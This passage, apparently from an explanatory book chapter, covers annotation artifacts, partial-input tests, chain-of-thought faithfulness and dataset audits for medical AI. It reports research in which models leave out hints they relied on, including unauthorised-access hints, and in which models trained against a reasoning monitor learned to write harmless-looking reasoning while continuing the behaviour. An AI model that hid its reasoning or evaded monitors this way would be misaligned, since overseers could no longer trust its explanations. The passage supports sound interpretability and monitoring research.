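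Herlihy and Rudinger traced the clues to three clinical habits. To write an entailed sentence, physicians often replaced a specific term with a general one, such as "antibiotic" for clindamycin. For a neutral sentence, they often added a plausible cause, such as a drug overdose to explain a patient's confusion. For a contradiction, they often wrote that everything was fine, with a normal heart rhythm or normal blood sugar. The last habit was the strongest clue to the label, since 83.8% of the pairs that fit it were contradictions, while 57.8% of the "probable cause" pairs were neutral and 45.2% of the "general term" pairs were entailments. Here too, the instructions contained the pattern. For a patient with type II diabetes, they suggested "Patient suffers from a chronic condition" as a true sentence and normal insulin levels without medication as a false one.

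Language models produce stronger artifacts than either group. Proebsting and Poliak had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B write hypotheses from the instructions given to SNLI's workers, and trained classifiers on those hypotheses alone. The classifiers reached 96%, 91% and 86% accuracy, compared with 72% for the same type of classifier on the human-written data. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its roughly 45,000 contradictions. A classifier trained on the human hypotheses did better on GPT-4's (88%) than on new human ones, so GPT-4's hypotheses seem to contain the same artifacts as the workers', but in stronger form.

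Testing on a second dataset may not expose the shortcut, because the people who write examples for different datasets share habits. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, trained a hypothesis-only model on SNLI. Its AUC was 0.85 on SNLI and 0.63 to 0.64 on MultiNLI, but fell to 0.51 on JOCI, where a program assembled the sentence pairs and people only judged them. A model trained on MultiNLI's hypotheses scored 0.46 on JOCI, slightly worse than guessing.

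The same problem affects multiple-choice benchmarks for current language models. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the right option without seeing the question.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% |
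| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

MMLU-Pro was meant to be harder than MMLU, but its answers are easier to guess from the options alone, relative to chance. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that such options are easier to tell apart from the right one. Medical exams have the same problem. In *PersianMedQA* (2025), a Gemini model that saw only the four options was right 35.6% of the time overall and 46.8% of the time in medical ethics, where phrases such as "informed consent" tend to indicate the right answer.

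### The partial-input test

All of these results come from the *partial-input test*, which removes the necessary evidence and measures how much a model can answer anyway. Feng and colleagues describe it in four steps:

1. Choose a part of the input that should not be enough to answer, such as the hypothesis.
2. Delete everything else from every training and test example.
3. Train a new model from scratch on what remains.
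4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test examples.

A partial-input score is informative only when compared with the score for always giving the most common answer. Researchers can also run the test on image tasks by masking the lungs in a radiograph or withholding the image altogether. A text-only model has beaten radiologists on an X-ray benchmark.

Many recent benchmarks have no training set, so researchers often skip the third step and prompt an existing model with the reduced input. The resulting score may reflect the model's general knowledge as much as any pattern in the benchmark. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, separate the two. They divide the test questions into five parts, train a text-only model on four and score it on the fifth, and repeat this until each part has been held out once. Then they subtract the score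 the same model had before training.

On VSI-Bench, which asks spatial questions about videos, training raised the score without the video from 24.7 to 42.7. Much of the benchmark follows learnable patterns. For example, the answer to more than half of its counting questions is "2". On MMMU, a set of knowledge-heavy questions about images, training made almost no difference (34.2 before, 33.6 after), but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. Brown, Yang and colleagues attribute this mostly to GPT-4o's prior knowledge.

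Some benchmark makers now run such tests before release. *LongSocialBench* (2026), a benchmark about online discussions, includes tests with reduced input, with shuffled threads and without answer options. Removing the options lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points but barely changed the ranking of the 18 models.

### What a high score shows

A high score on the reduced input shows that a shortcut is available in the data, but not that models trained on the full input use it. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that models do use it after dividing the test examples into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. One of the best NLI models of the time scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. Part of this gap could arise because the hard examples are also harder for a model that compares the sentences properly.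 And since the hypothesis-only classifier gets every hard example wrong by definition, a model that gets 72.7% of them right must be using something else as well.

The partial-input test is limited because it examines a different model from the one trained on full inputs, as Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues explain in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023). The tested model learned to rely on the hypothesis because it had nothing else. Running the original model on the hypothesis alone does not solve this, because that model has never seen such an input and may behave oddly as a result.

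Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested the full-input model directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took 300 SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had classified correctly, and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed, leaving the hypothesis as it was. In one example, the hypothesis has a little girl riding her ox in a desert. The original premise puts her in a green field, so the label is contradiction. The edited premise has the ox carrying her through the Sahara, so the label becomes entailment. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would give the same answer as before, which would now be wrong.

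The full-input model, RoBERTa, gave the new label in about 73% of cases, compared with 16% for a word-based model that also saw both sentences. This suggests that RoBERTa was using the premise, even though its training data were full of artifacts. It was right 90% of the time when the edit turned a contradiction into an entailment, but only 42% of the time when the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment. It may still have treated the added details typical of neutral hypotheses as a sign of that label. A model can use both the evidence and the shortcut, so a response to the premise does not rule out the artifact's influence.

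Elazar and colleagues automated the idea by replacing each premise with a random one, which almost always makes "neutral" the right answer. Across ten datasets and four tasks, the models' reliance on partial input depended mainly on the dataset. GPT-3 became more accurate with more worked examples in its prompt, but it also became less likely to change its answer when the premise was swapped. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this greater reliance on partial input.

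With recent models, a high partial-input score may not indicate a shortcut. Suppose the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could pick the can because it is the only drink, which would be a shortcut. It could also infer that the question is probably about recycling and answer that. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases by having models guess the missing question. On TruthfulQA, the models answered 83% of the questions from the options alone. After the researchers set aside those where the guessed question matched the real one, only 6% remained. Some of the matches may come from memory rather than inference, since 47% of TruthfulQA's questions appear online.

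Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, reached a similar conclusion by reading the reasoning that models wrote when they answered without seeing the question. The models sometimes described shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 as the "messiest" number, but more often recalled facts or inferred the question. This evidence is only as reliable as the stated reasoning, since a model could choose the odd one out and then write a legitimate-looking inference. The researchers checked, for example, that the reasoning mentioned cues they had planted in the options, and they treat the reasoning as "soft evidence".

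### What a low score shows

A low score does not show that the data are clean, because the clue may lie in how the two parts combine. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis in SNLI:

| Premise code | with B | with D | with F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
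| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word occurs with all three labels, so neither sentence's code indicates the label by itself. A model that sees both codes can determine the label from them without understanding either sentence. A partial-input test would not detect this shortcut, whichever sentence it used.

SNLI contains a natural version of the same problem. When Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model one additional word, the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. In one of these examples, the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was that a young boy is crying. Similar training examples, in which the child was smiling at the camera, were labelled "contradiction", although the word "camera" doesn't itself contradict crying.

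A low partial-input score can also mean that the model used in the test was too weak. GoldenSwag is a filtered version of the HellaSwag benchmark, designed partly to stop models from answering without the question, and prompted models did score lower on it without the question. But when Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the options alone, it scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

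### Why the artifact stays out of the explanation

If a model labels the hypothesis about the bamboo sticks a contradiction because it contains the word "not", it can still explain that the woman is selling her sticks and must therefore be taking money for them. This explanation compares the two sentences correctly, and a competent reader would accept it. Quoting the word "not" in the explanation wouldn't expose the shortcut either, because the word is part of the hypothesis's meaning and therefore also part of the evidence. This differs from the X-ray case, where the drain and the pleural line are separate features.

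Models can also learn this style of explanation from people. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected a human explanation for every training pair in SNLI. They gave annotators the label and, for contradictions, required them to highlight at least one word in each sentence and use the highlighted words in the explanation. For example, one annotator explained that a person who holds a stick is not empty-handed. These explanations give good reasons for the label, and annotators had no reason to mention that negation is common in contradictions. A model trained on them learns to write comparisons of the two sentences, regardless of what determines its labels. In one of their systems, the classifier chose the label first and a separate component then wrote an explanation for it.

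Camburu and colleagues found that artifacts help much less with writing explanations than with choosing labels. A model that saw only the hypothesis got 66 of 100 labels right but fewer than 7 of 100 explanations. It could not compare the hypothesis with the premise, which it never saw. A model that sees both sentences can choose the label using artifacts in the hypothesis and still write an explanation that compares the two.

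*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) describes a direct check on models trained to explain their answers. The researchers inserted words into the input until the predicted label changed, then looked for those words in the new explanation. For between 37% and 59% of the examples, depending on the model and dataset, they found an unfaithful explanation, meaning one that did not mention the inserted word that had changed the answer.

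## Why stated reasoning can leave the shortcut out

A radiologist who accepts the report on the collapsed lung is making an inference, usually without spelling it out:

1. The model cites a pleural line.
2. The line is on the film.
3. A pleural line justifies the answer "pneumothorax".
4. So the model answered "pneumothorax" because of the line.

The radiologist can check the first three statements by reading the report, looking at the film and applying some medical knowledge. The conclusion is about what caused the model's answer, and none of the earlier statements is about that.

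### From citing a feature to relying on it

Three models could write the same report even if one relies on the pleural line, one relies on the drain, and one reports a pneumothorax when it detects either.

| Film | Relies on the line | Relies on the drain | Accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line and drain | Pneumothorax | Pneumothorax | Pneumothorax |
| Line only | Pneumothorax | None | Pneumothorax |
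| Drain only | None | Pneumothorax | Pneumothorax |
| Neither | None | None | None |

On a film with both the line and the drain, all three models give the same answer, and a report that cites the line would sound equally convincing from each of them. Telling them apart requires films with only one of the two. The model that accepts either cue is the hardest to describe. Erasing just one cue leaves its answer unchanged because the other is enough. Its report is partly right about the line, but a reader would not learn that the model also gives the diagnosis when it sees a drain beside a healthy lung.

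A model may also settle on its answer before it composes the explanation. The e-SNLI system that chose a label first and then wrote a justification did so by design. A model that writes a chain of thought may also settle on its answer before it finishes the reasoning, or even before it starts, although the answer appears after the reasoning on the page. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues, who read models' internal states and found that models often commit to an answer early and then go on writing reasoning that no longer affects it. Deleting a step can reveal the same thing. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that explained why the square root of 144 is 12 and still answered 12 after researchers removed the step "144 = 12 × 12".

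Even a real feature can support either answer, depending on how the model weighs it. Suppose a film shows a faint line near the edge of the lung. It could be the pleural line or a fold of the patient's skin, which looks similar on an X-ray. A model that leans toward "pneumothorax" because of a drain can write that the line is thin and sharp and that few blood vessels are visible beyond it. Without the drain, the same model might write that the line is a skin fold and that some vessels continue past it. Both accounts describe the film fairly, and a radiologist might accept either, but neither mentions the drain, which caused the difference between them.

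We can therefore infer that the model relied on the features it cites only if we also assume that it would have written something different if the drain had determined its answer. There are several reasons to doubt this assumption.

### How the cue drops out of the text

Models that write radiology reports learn from human explanations, as the models trained on e-SNLI did. A radiologist who dictates a report describes the lung, the line and the air, and may list the drain as a device, but doesn't cite it as the reason for the diagnosis. A model trained to produce similar reports learns to write what the radiologist would have written, and its training doesn't require the reasons it states to match the features it used.

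A model can also act on a cue without writing it down. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* proposes that this matters more than any habit of omission learned in training. Statements in a chain of thought generally serve a purpose, such as tracking an intermediate result, and mentioning a hint may not help the model make progress. Similarly, once a drain has made "pneumothorax" more likely, the model doesn't need to write "there is a drain" to finish the report.

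Much of a model's computation never appears in its written reasoning. Barez and colleagues explain that a language model processes many things in parallel, whereas a written explanation is a single sequence of steps. In one of their examples, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the standard method of adding the digits and carrying the one. In another example, a model wrote that the hypotenuse of a triangle was 16, then used the correct value of 13 in a later step without noting the correction, so anyone following the written steps would have reached the wrong answer.

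OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that this problem will grow. Models that are better at predicting text after pretraining can also do more reasoning without writing it out. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. OpenAI calls its measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies, but concludes from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

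Some developers try to guarantee faithful explanations through a model's design. In a *select-then-predict* model, a selector picks a few words from the input, and a predictor assigns the label from those words alone. The selected words serve as the explanation, since the label depends on them. But the selector reads the whole input, and developers often train the two parts together, so the selector can infer the label from a shortcut and encode it in its choice of words.

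Suppose such a system reads doctors' notes, and most notes contain both "reduced breath sounds" and "comfortable at rest". The selector picks the first phrase if the note mentions a drain and the second if it doesn't. The predictor learns which phrase goes with which label. A reader sees a diagnosis based on reduced breath sounds, a legitimate sign of a collapsed lung. Hiding that phrase from the predictor might even change the label, which would seem to confirm the explanation, even though the selector chose the phrase because the note mentioned a drain.

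Developers can also cause omissions by rewarding models for reasoning that looks right. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which the training reward depended partly on a monitor that read the chain of thought. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing the behaviour the monitor was supposed to catch. Similarly, if a developer penalised every report that gave a drain as evidence, the model might stop mentioning drains but still rely on them.

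### Planting a cue and reading the explanation

In the hospital cases, nobody knew in advance which cue the model was using. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a cue themselves and checking whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. As Barez and colleagues describe the experiment, the prompts contained multiple-choice questions with the options rearranged so that the correct one was always in the same position. The models then often chose that position on a new question, even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% across a set of tasks. Their explanations never mentioned the position and instead justified whichever option the model had picked.

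The position is a small-scale shortcut. These were early models, however, and newer ones write much longer reasoning before they answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these *reasoning models*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The procedure was as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option.
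3. Check whether the hint influenced the answer.
4. Where it did, check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Of the six types of hint, some were fairly neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours an answer, or invented metadata containing it. Others suggested misconduct, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Averaged over all six types, Claude mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

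Explanations that left the hint out were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not account for the omissions. Explanations also tended to mention the hint less often on harder questions. Anthropic then trained Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, rewarding only correct answers, hoping that a model that depended more on its written reasoning would disclose more. The disclosure rate rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

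These hints appeared only in the prompt, whereas a model learns a shortcut during training. In an experiment closer to shortcut learning, Anthropic trained models on questions with deliberately incorrect hints and rewarded them for choosing the hinted answer. The models learned to exploit the hints in over 99% of cases, but in most of the settings they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. In Anthropic's example, a question asks whether red meat, dietary fat, fish or obesity increases the risk of cancer. After a hint that the answer is fish, the model writes a long argument for fish and never refers to the hint.

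Anthropic acknowledges that the experiments were somewhat contrived and that the questions were too easy to require written reasoning. On a harder task, a model might have to write down the features it is using. This limitation matters less for X-rays than for mathematics, because a network can detect a chest drain and raise its estimate of pneumothorax without needing to write out intermediate steps.

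Counting only changed answers also understates how far a cue reaches. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured how hints change the probability of each answer in three families of open models. They attributed the hint to a professor, a friend or a dog. On average, a hint raised the log odds of the suggested answer by a roughly constant amount, δ. If *p* is the probability of that answer without the hint and *q* the probability with it, then

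log [*q* / (1 − *q*)] ≈ log [*p* / (1 − *p*)] + δ

Suppose δ, a shift in log-odds, is 2, using natural logarithms. An answer with a probability of 10% rises to 45%, one with 50% rises to 88%, and one with 90% rises to 98.5%. In the last case the model would almost certainly have given the same answer without the shift, so an experiment that looks for changed answers would record no influence. Most films with a drain are like this, because they usually show a real pneumothorax as well. Guo and colleagues also found that the shift persisted when the prompt described the source as inaccurate or warned the model not to trust it. The models sometimes admitted the influence, as when one wrote, "I must trust the Dog's intuition."

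### Which hints models disclose

The low figures for Claude and R1 do not hold for every model. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, using six hints modelled on Anthropic's that all pointed to wrong answers. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models between 39.7% and 89.9%. The number of parameters a model used was almost unrelated to its rate.

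The type of hint made a large difference:

| Hint | What the prompt contains | Acknowledged when followed |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A claim that the model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| Metadata | An answer key in tags attached to the question | 69.9% |
| Grader | A statement that the automatic grader expects this letter | 77.7% |
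| Unauthorised access | An answer supposedly taken from a protected answer key | 79.4% |

Young left the sixth hint out of this comparison. That hint put the target answer first among the options without adding any text, and models followed it in only 186 cases. It is also the hint most like a hospital marker, because the prompt doesn't explain what the cue means. The table therefore provides little evidence about the kind of cue that matters most in medical images.

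R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints it followed in Young's experiment, against 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judges applied different criteria. A judge's criteria can change the result considerably. In a companion study, Young (2026) applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 reasoning texts, so differences in the scores could not come from the models or the hints. The overall acknowledgment rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Qwen3.5-27B's rate was 68.3% when Claude Sonnet 4 was the classifier, which ranked Qwen seventh of the 12 models. Its rate was 98.9%, the highest of the 12, under a method that first searched for telltale words and used other judges only when it found none.

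Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of disclosure. A search for words such as "professor" counts any mention of the hint. A judge deciding whether the answer depended on the hint will reject some of these mentions, for example when the model mentions the professor but then argues for the answer on other grounds. The stricter criterion is closer to what an auditor wants to know, but the judge can estimate reliance only from the explanation whose reliability is in doubt.

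How much a reader learns about the shortcut also depends on which text they see. Reasoning models often produce a long "thinking" text followed by a shorter answer, and many users read only the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young searched both texts for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had followed it. These words appeared only in the thinking in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. None of GPT-OSS-120B's answers contained them in its 819 cases. The keywords are crude, since "consistent" counts as a sign of the consistency hint but is also an ordinary word in scientific reasoning. Even so, a doctor who receives only the final report would probably see much less disclosure than a developer who can read both texts.

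Young tested only incorrect hints, but a shortcut in medical data usually points to the right answer. A 2026 replication compared correct and incorrect hints, using the original six hints on thirty models, including recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. All thirty followed some incorrect hints, although Anthropic had reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 hardly used such hints in some settings. When the hint they followed was correct, all thirty disclosed it less often, with a median gap of 34 percentage points.

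Part of this gap comes from how the experiment works. A correct hint can change an answer only if the model got the question wrong without it, and a model sometimes gets such a question right on a second try without the hint's help. When questions that a model had ever answered correctly without the hint were excluded, the median gap was still 19 points. The numbers for correct hints are less certain, because most models had got only a few dozen of the eligible questions wrong. Many of the newest models also reveal only a summary of their reasoning. But Young cites a result in the same direction from Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to R1. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

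Models are probably less likely to mention a correct hint because ordinary reasoning can support the same answer without it. A model that follows a wrong hint has to justify a false answer, and citing the professor who suggested it is one way to do so. If this explanation is right, disclosure rates measured with incorrect hints overestimate how often models would disclose shortcuts such as drains and hospital markers, which often point to the correct answer.

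Correct hints are also harder to judge. In one of the replication's cases, R1 analysed a contract law question at length and reached option B on legal grounds, but it also noted that the question's metadata gave B as the answer and that it should align with that. Claude 3 Opus judged that R1 had relied on the metadata. Claude Opus 4.8 judged that it had not, because the legal analysis would have led to B anyway. Determining which judgment was right would require running R1 again on the same question with the metadata changed.

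### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Researchers disagree about what these omissions show. Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought alone does not explain a model's answer. They require a faithful explanation to disclose all the critical causes, contain steps that matter to the answer, and support a conclusion that depends on those steps. They also usually want the reasoning to be sound, but accept that a model can describe its own bad reasoning faithfully. An explanation that leaves out a decisive hint fails these standards.

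They consider this a practical problem as well as a conceptual one. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning and estimated that 21.7% based a method or a safety claim on the assumption that the text reflects the model's computation. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replied to an earlier version of this argument. They point out that any explanation in words has to compress what happened in the model, so one that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They repeated the hint experiment on three small models and found that, in every setting, at least 80% of the explanations were unfaithful by the usual criterion. They then tested these explanations in other ways.

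One test replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had been contributing to it. In many settings, the answer changed for more than 20% of the explanations that had been called unfaithful because they omitted the hint, and in one setting it changed for 60%. So some of these explanations were helping to produce the answer, though the test doesn't show what else contributed to it.

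Another test asked whether the model would mention the hint if it had more chances. Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 responses to each question and kept the *n* responses that followed the hint. If *c* of those mention it, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen responses does so is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With the professor hint and 16 responses, this came to nearly 90% for Gemma 3, though it stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the hint shaped the reasoning throughout and that individual explanations merely left it out.

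A model can be unlikely to mention a hint in any one response but likely to mention it at least once in 16. If it mentions the hint in 13% of its responses, independently each time, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. A doctor who reads a single report has only a 13% chance of seeing a mention, but an auditor can generate the report many times and look for one that mentions the drain. This takes little compute and sometimes helps, though it would not have worked for every hint in this experiment. In the three small models, extra responses barely increased disclosure of the metadata hint or of black squares marking the suggested option. A larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, did mention these hints more often with more responses, but the gains were smaller than for the professor hint.

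The strongest part of the reply separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. It can act directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Zaman and Srivastava measured the probability of the hinted answer in mixed conditions, combining a prompt of one kind with reasoning written for the other:

- Direct effect = *p*(hint, original reasoning) − *p*(no hint, original reasoning)
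- Indirect effect = *p*(no hint, reasoning written with the hint) − *p*(no hint, original reasoning)

Suppose the probability of the hinted answer is 0.10 with neither change, 0.35 after adding only the hint, and 0.40 after substituting only the reasoning written with the hint present. The direct effect is then 0.25 and the indirect effect 0.30. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero in all three small models on all three datasets, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. For the metadata hint, the direct effect was generally larger, which suggests that more of the explanation was after-the-fact justification.

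In the X-ray example, an indirect effect would mean that the drain leads the model to describe a faint line as a pleural line, which then pushes the answer toward pneumothorax. The report would be part of how the model reached its diagnosis but would not reveal why the model read the line that way. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* likewise holds that such explanations are often more than after-the-fact rationalisations.

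Zaman and Srivastava argue that leaving out the hint does not prove a chain of thought unfaithful. They do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful. They accept that generating many responses might just pick out the occasional faithful one, but argue that the different results for different hints make this unlikely. Their automatic judge was weak. Only 36% of the explanations it flagged as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the explanations that did. The findings from the tests that alter the reasoning held when they repeated those tests using only explanations with no hint words. But false positives could inflate the figures from generating many responses, since each additional response gives the judge another chance to find a mention that isn't there.

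Barez and colleagues do not require an explanation to describe every internal computation. If a model takes a shortcut without writing it down but its written steps still contribute, they call the explanation "lossy, not false". They also accept that written reasoning helps people communicate with models and monitor them, and that it may be a necessary part of the computation in difficult tasks. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) similarly argues for treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad for memory and planning. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, thinks most safety analyses may not need a complete account. In their 2026 version, Barez and colleagues acknowledge that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount of it remains dangerous.

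They also discuss a medical case close to the one in this chapter, in which a model copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and explains it with textbook knowledge. The explanation can help a doctor understand and verify the diagnosis, but it can also hide a systematic error that someone would find only by examining how the model reached its answer.

### What an auditor can conclude from silence

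In the opening case, both sides would call the report unfaithful, because the pleural line it cites has no effect on the answer. If the line had contributed a little, Zaman and Srivastava might call the report incomplete instead. In both cases, the model could miss a patient with an untreated pneumothorax, so the auditor needs to know about the drain whether the report is called unfaithful or incomplete.

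Zaman and Srivastava describe the hint experiment as a test of whether a model reports its sensitivity to a *known* intervention. The researchers added the professor's hint themselves, so they knew what to look for. An auditor reading a thousand radiology reports that look sound doesn't know what to look for and can't tell from the reports what they omit.

When an auditor already suspects a particular cue, disclosure rates allow a rough estimate of how likely it is that the model used the cue even though its report doesn't cite it. Suppose that before reading the report, the auditor thinks the model is equally likely to have used the drain or not, and that the model cites the drain only if it used it. If the model discloses a used cue with probability *d*, the probability that it used the drain, given that the report doesn't cite it, is (1 − *d*) / (2 − *d*).

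| Disclosure rate | Where the rate comes from | Chance the model used the drain, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Upper limit in most of Anthropic's trained settings | 49% |
| 25% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with hints in the prompt | 43% |
| 75% | DeepSeek-R1 in Young's experiment | 20% |
| 90% | The most open model in Young's experiment | 9% |

If a model mentioned the shortcuts it used at the highest rate, a shortcut's absence from its stated reasoning would be fairly reassuring, but at the lowest rate that absence would give the auditor almost no evidence. No one has measured the rate for a chest drain in a radiology model. The model learned to use the drain in training, and the drain usually points to the right answer, both of which suggest that the rate is low.

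## Auditing the data for available shortcuts

An auditor who doesn't know which cue a model might be using can start with its training data. The auditor takes the attributes stored with each example, such as the patient's age, the hospital or the scanner, and checks which ones predict the label and which of those a model could read from its input. This data audit uses neither the model nor its explanations, so it works equally well however convincing the explanations are.

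### Utility

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, an audit method developed at Johns Hopkins University with the US Food and Drug Administration. It scores each attribute on *utility*, which is how much the attribute reveals about the label, and *detectability*, which is how well a network can recover the attribute from the input. A likely shortcut scores high on both, since a model cannot exploit a cue that it can't recover from its input.

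Utility is the mutual information between the attribute *A* and the label *Y*:

MI(*A*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *A*)

H(*Y*) is the entropy of the label, which measures how uncertain the label is before anything else is known. H(*Y* | *A*) is the average uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. For a yes-or-no label that is "yes" with probability *p*, the entropy in bits is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). It peaks at 1 bit when both answers are equally common.

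In this invented example, two hospitals each supply 500 films:

| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| North Hospital | 200 | 300 |
| South Hospital | 50 | 450 |

A quarter of all films show a pneumothorax, so H(*Y*) is 0.811 bits. The share is 40% at North (entropy 0.971) and 10% at South (0.469), and the two entropies average 0.720. The mutual information is therefore 0.811 − 0.720 = 0.091 bits.

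A utility this small can still help a model considerably. A rule that labels every North film positive and every South film negative would catch 80% of the pneumothoraces and clear 60% of the other films. Its AUC would be 0.70, by the same formula as for the hospital-only pneumonia rule.

Rebalancing removes this utility. If the auditor keeps only 75 of South's 450 negative films, the share of pneumothorax is 40% at both hospitals. H(*Y*) and H(*Y* | *A*) are then both 0.971, so the mutual information is zero. The hospitals can supply different numbers of films as long as the proportion with disease is the same. But this discards 375 films, and the remaining ones may still be unbalanced in other ways, such as in how many patients have drains.

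### Detectability

Estimating detectability requires training a network, though not the diagnostic model itself. G-AUDIT does it as follows:

1. Divide the dataset into several parts.
2. Hold out one part and train a network on the others to predict the attribute from the input.
3. Use that network to predict the attribute in the held-out part.
4. Repeat until every example has a prediction, *Â*.
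5. Calculate MI(*A*; *Â*), the mutual information between the true attribute and the prediction.

Drenkow and colleagues scale both scores and adjust them for chance, so they are not directly comparable with the bits in the invented example.

The procedure can overstate how detectable an attribute is when the disease affects how the image looks. Suppose a dataset records which patients have a chest drain, but someone has cropped every drain out of the films. A network could still guess fairly well who has a drain by recognising a collapsed lung, since patients with a collapsed lung are more likely to have a drain. G-AUDIT therefore trains separate networks for patients with and without the disease, which makes the disease much less useful for guessing the attribute.

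Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the problem in *Data AUDIT*, an earlier version of the method, using an "invisible artifact". They left a set of skin images unchanged but gave each a random tag correlated with whether the lesion was malignant. Networks predicted the tag well above chance, although nothing in the images corresponded to it. Once the researchers controlled for the diagnosis, the tag no longer appeared detectable. The correction did not hide cues that were in the images, since networks still detected added noise too faint for a person to see.

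Controlling for the label can be a mistake when the inputs influence the label, as when a model predicts death from a patient's condition. Suppose that serious wounds and serious disease are unrelated but both can be fatal. Among patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had a serious disease, so looking only at patients who died creates a correlation that doesn't exist among patients overall. In such cases G-AUDIT trains one network on everyone. The auditor therefore has to know or assume whether the inputs influence the label.

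### What G-AUDIT found

Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin-lesion images, with malignant or benign as the label.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
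| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year of collection and the image's original dimensions have the highest utility and are easy to detect. They have no medical connection with cancer, but they can be proxies for the camera or the clinic. The researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions before the audit, so the network must have inferred the original dimensions from other traces in the image. An audit restricted to age, sex and skin colour, the usual concerns in fairness research, would have missed these attributes.

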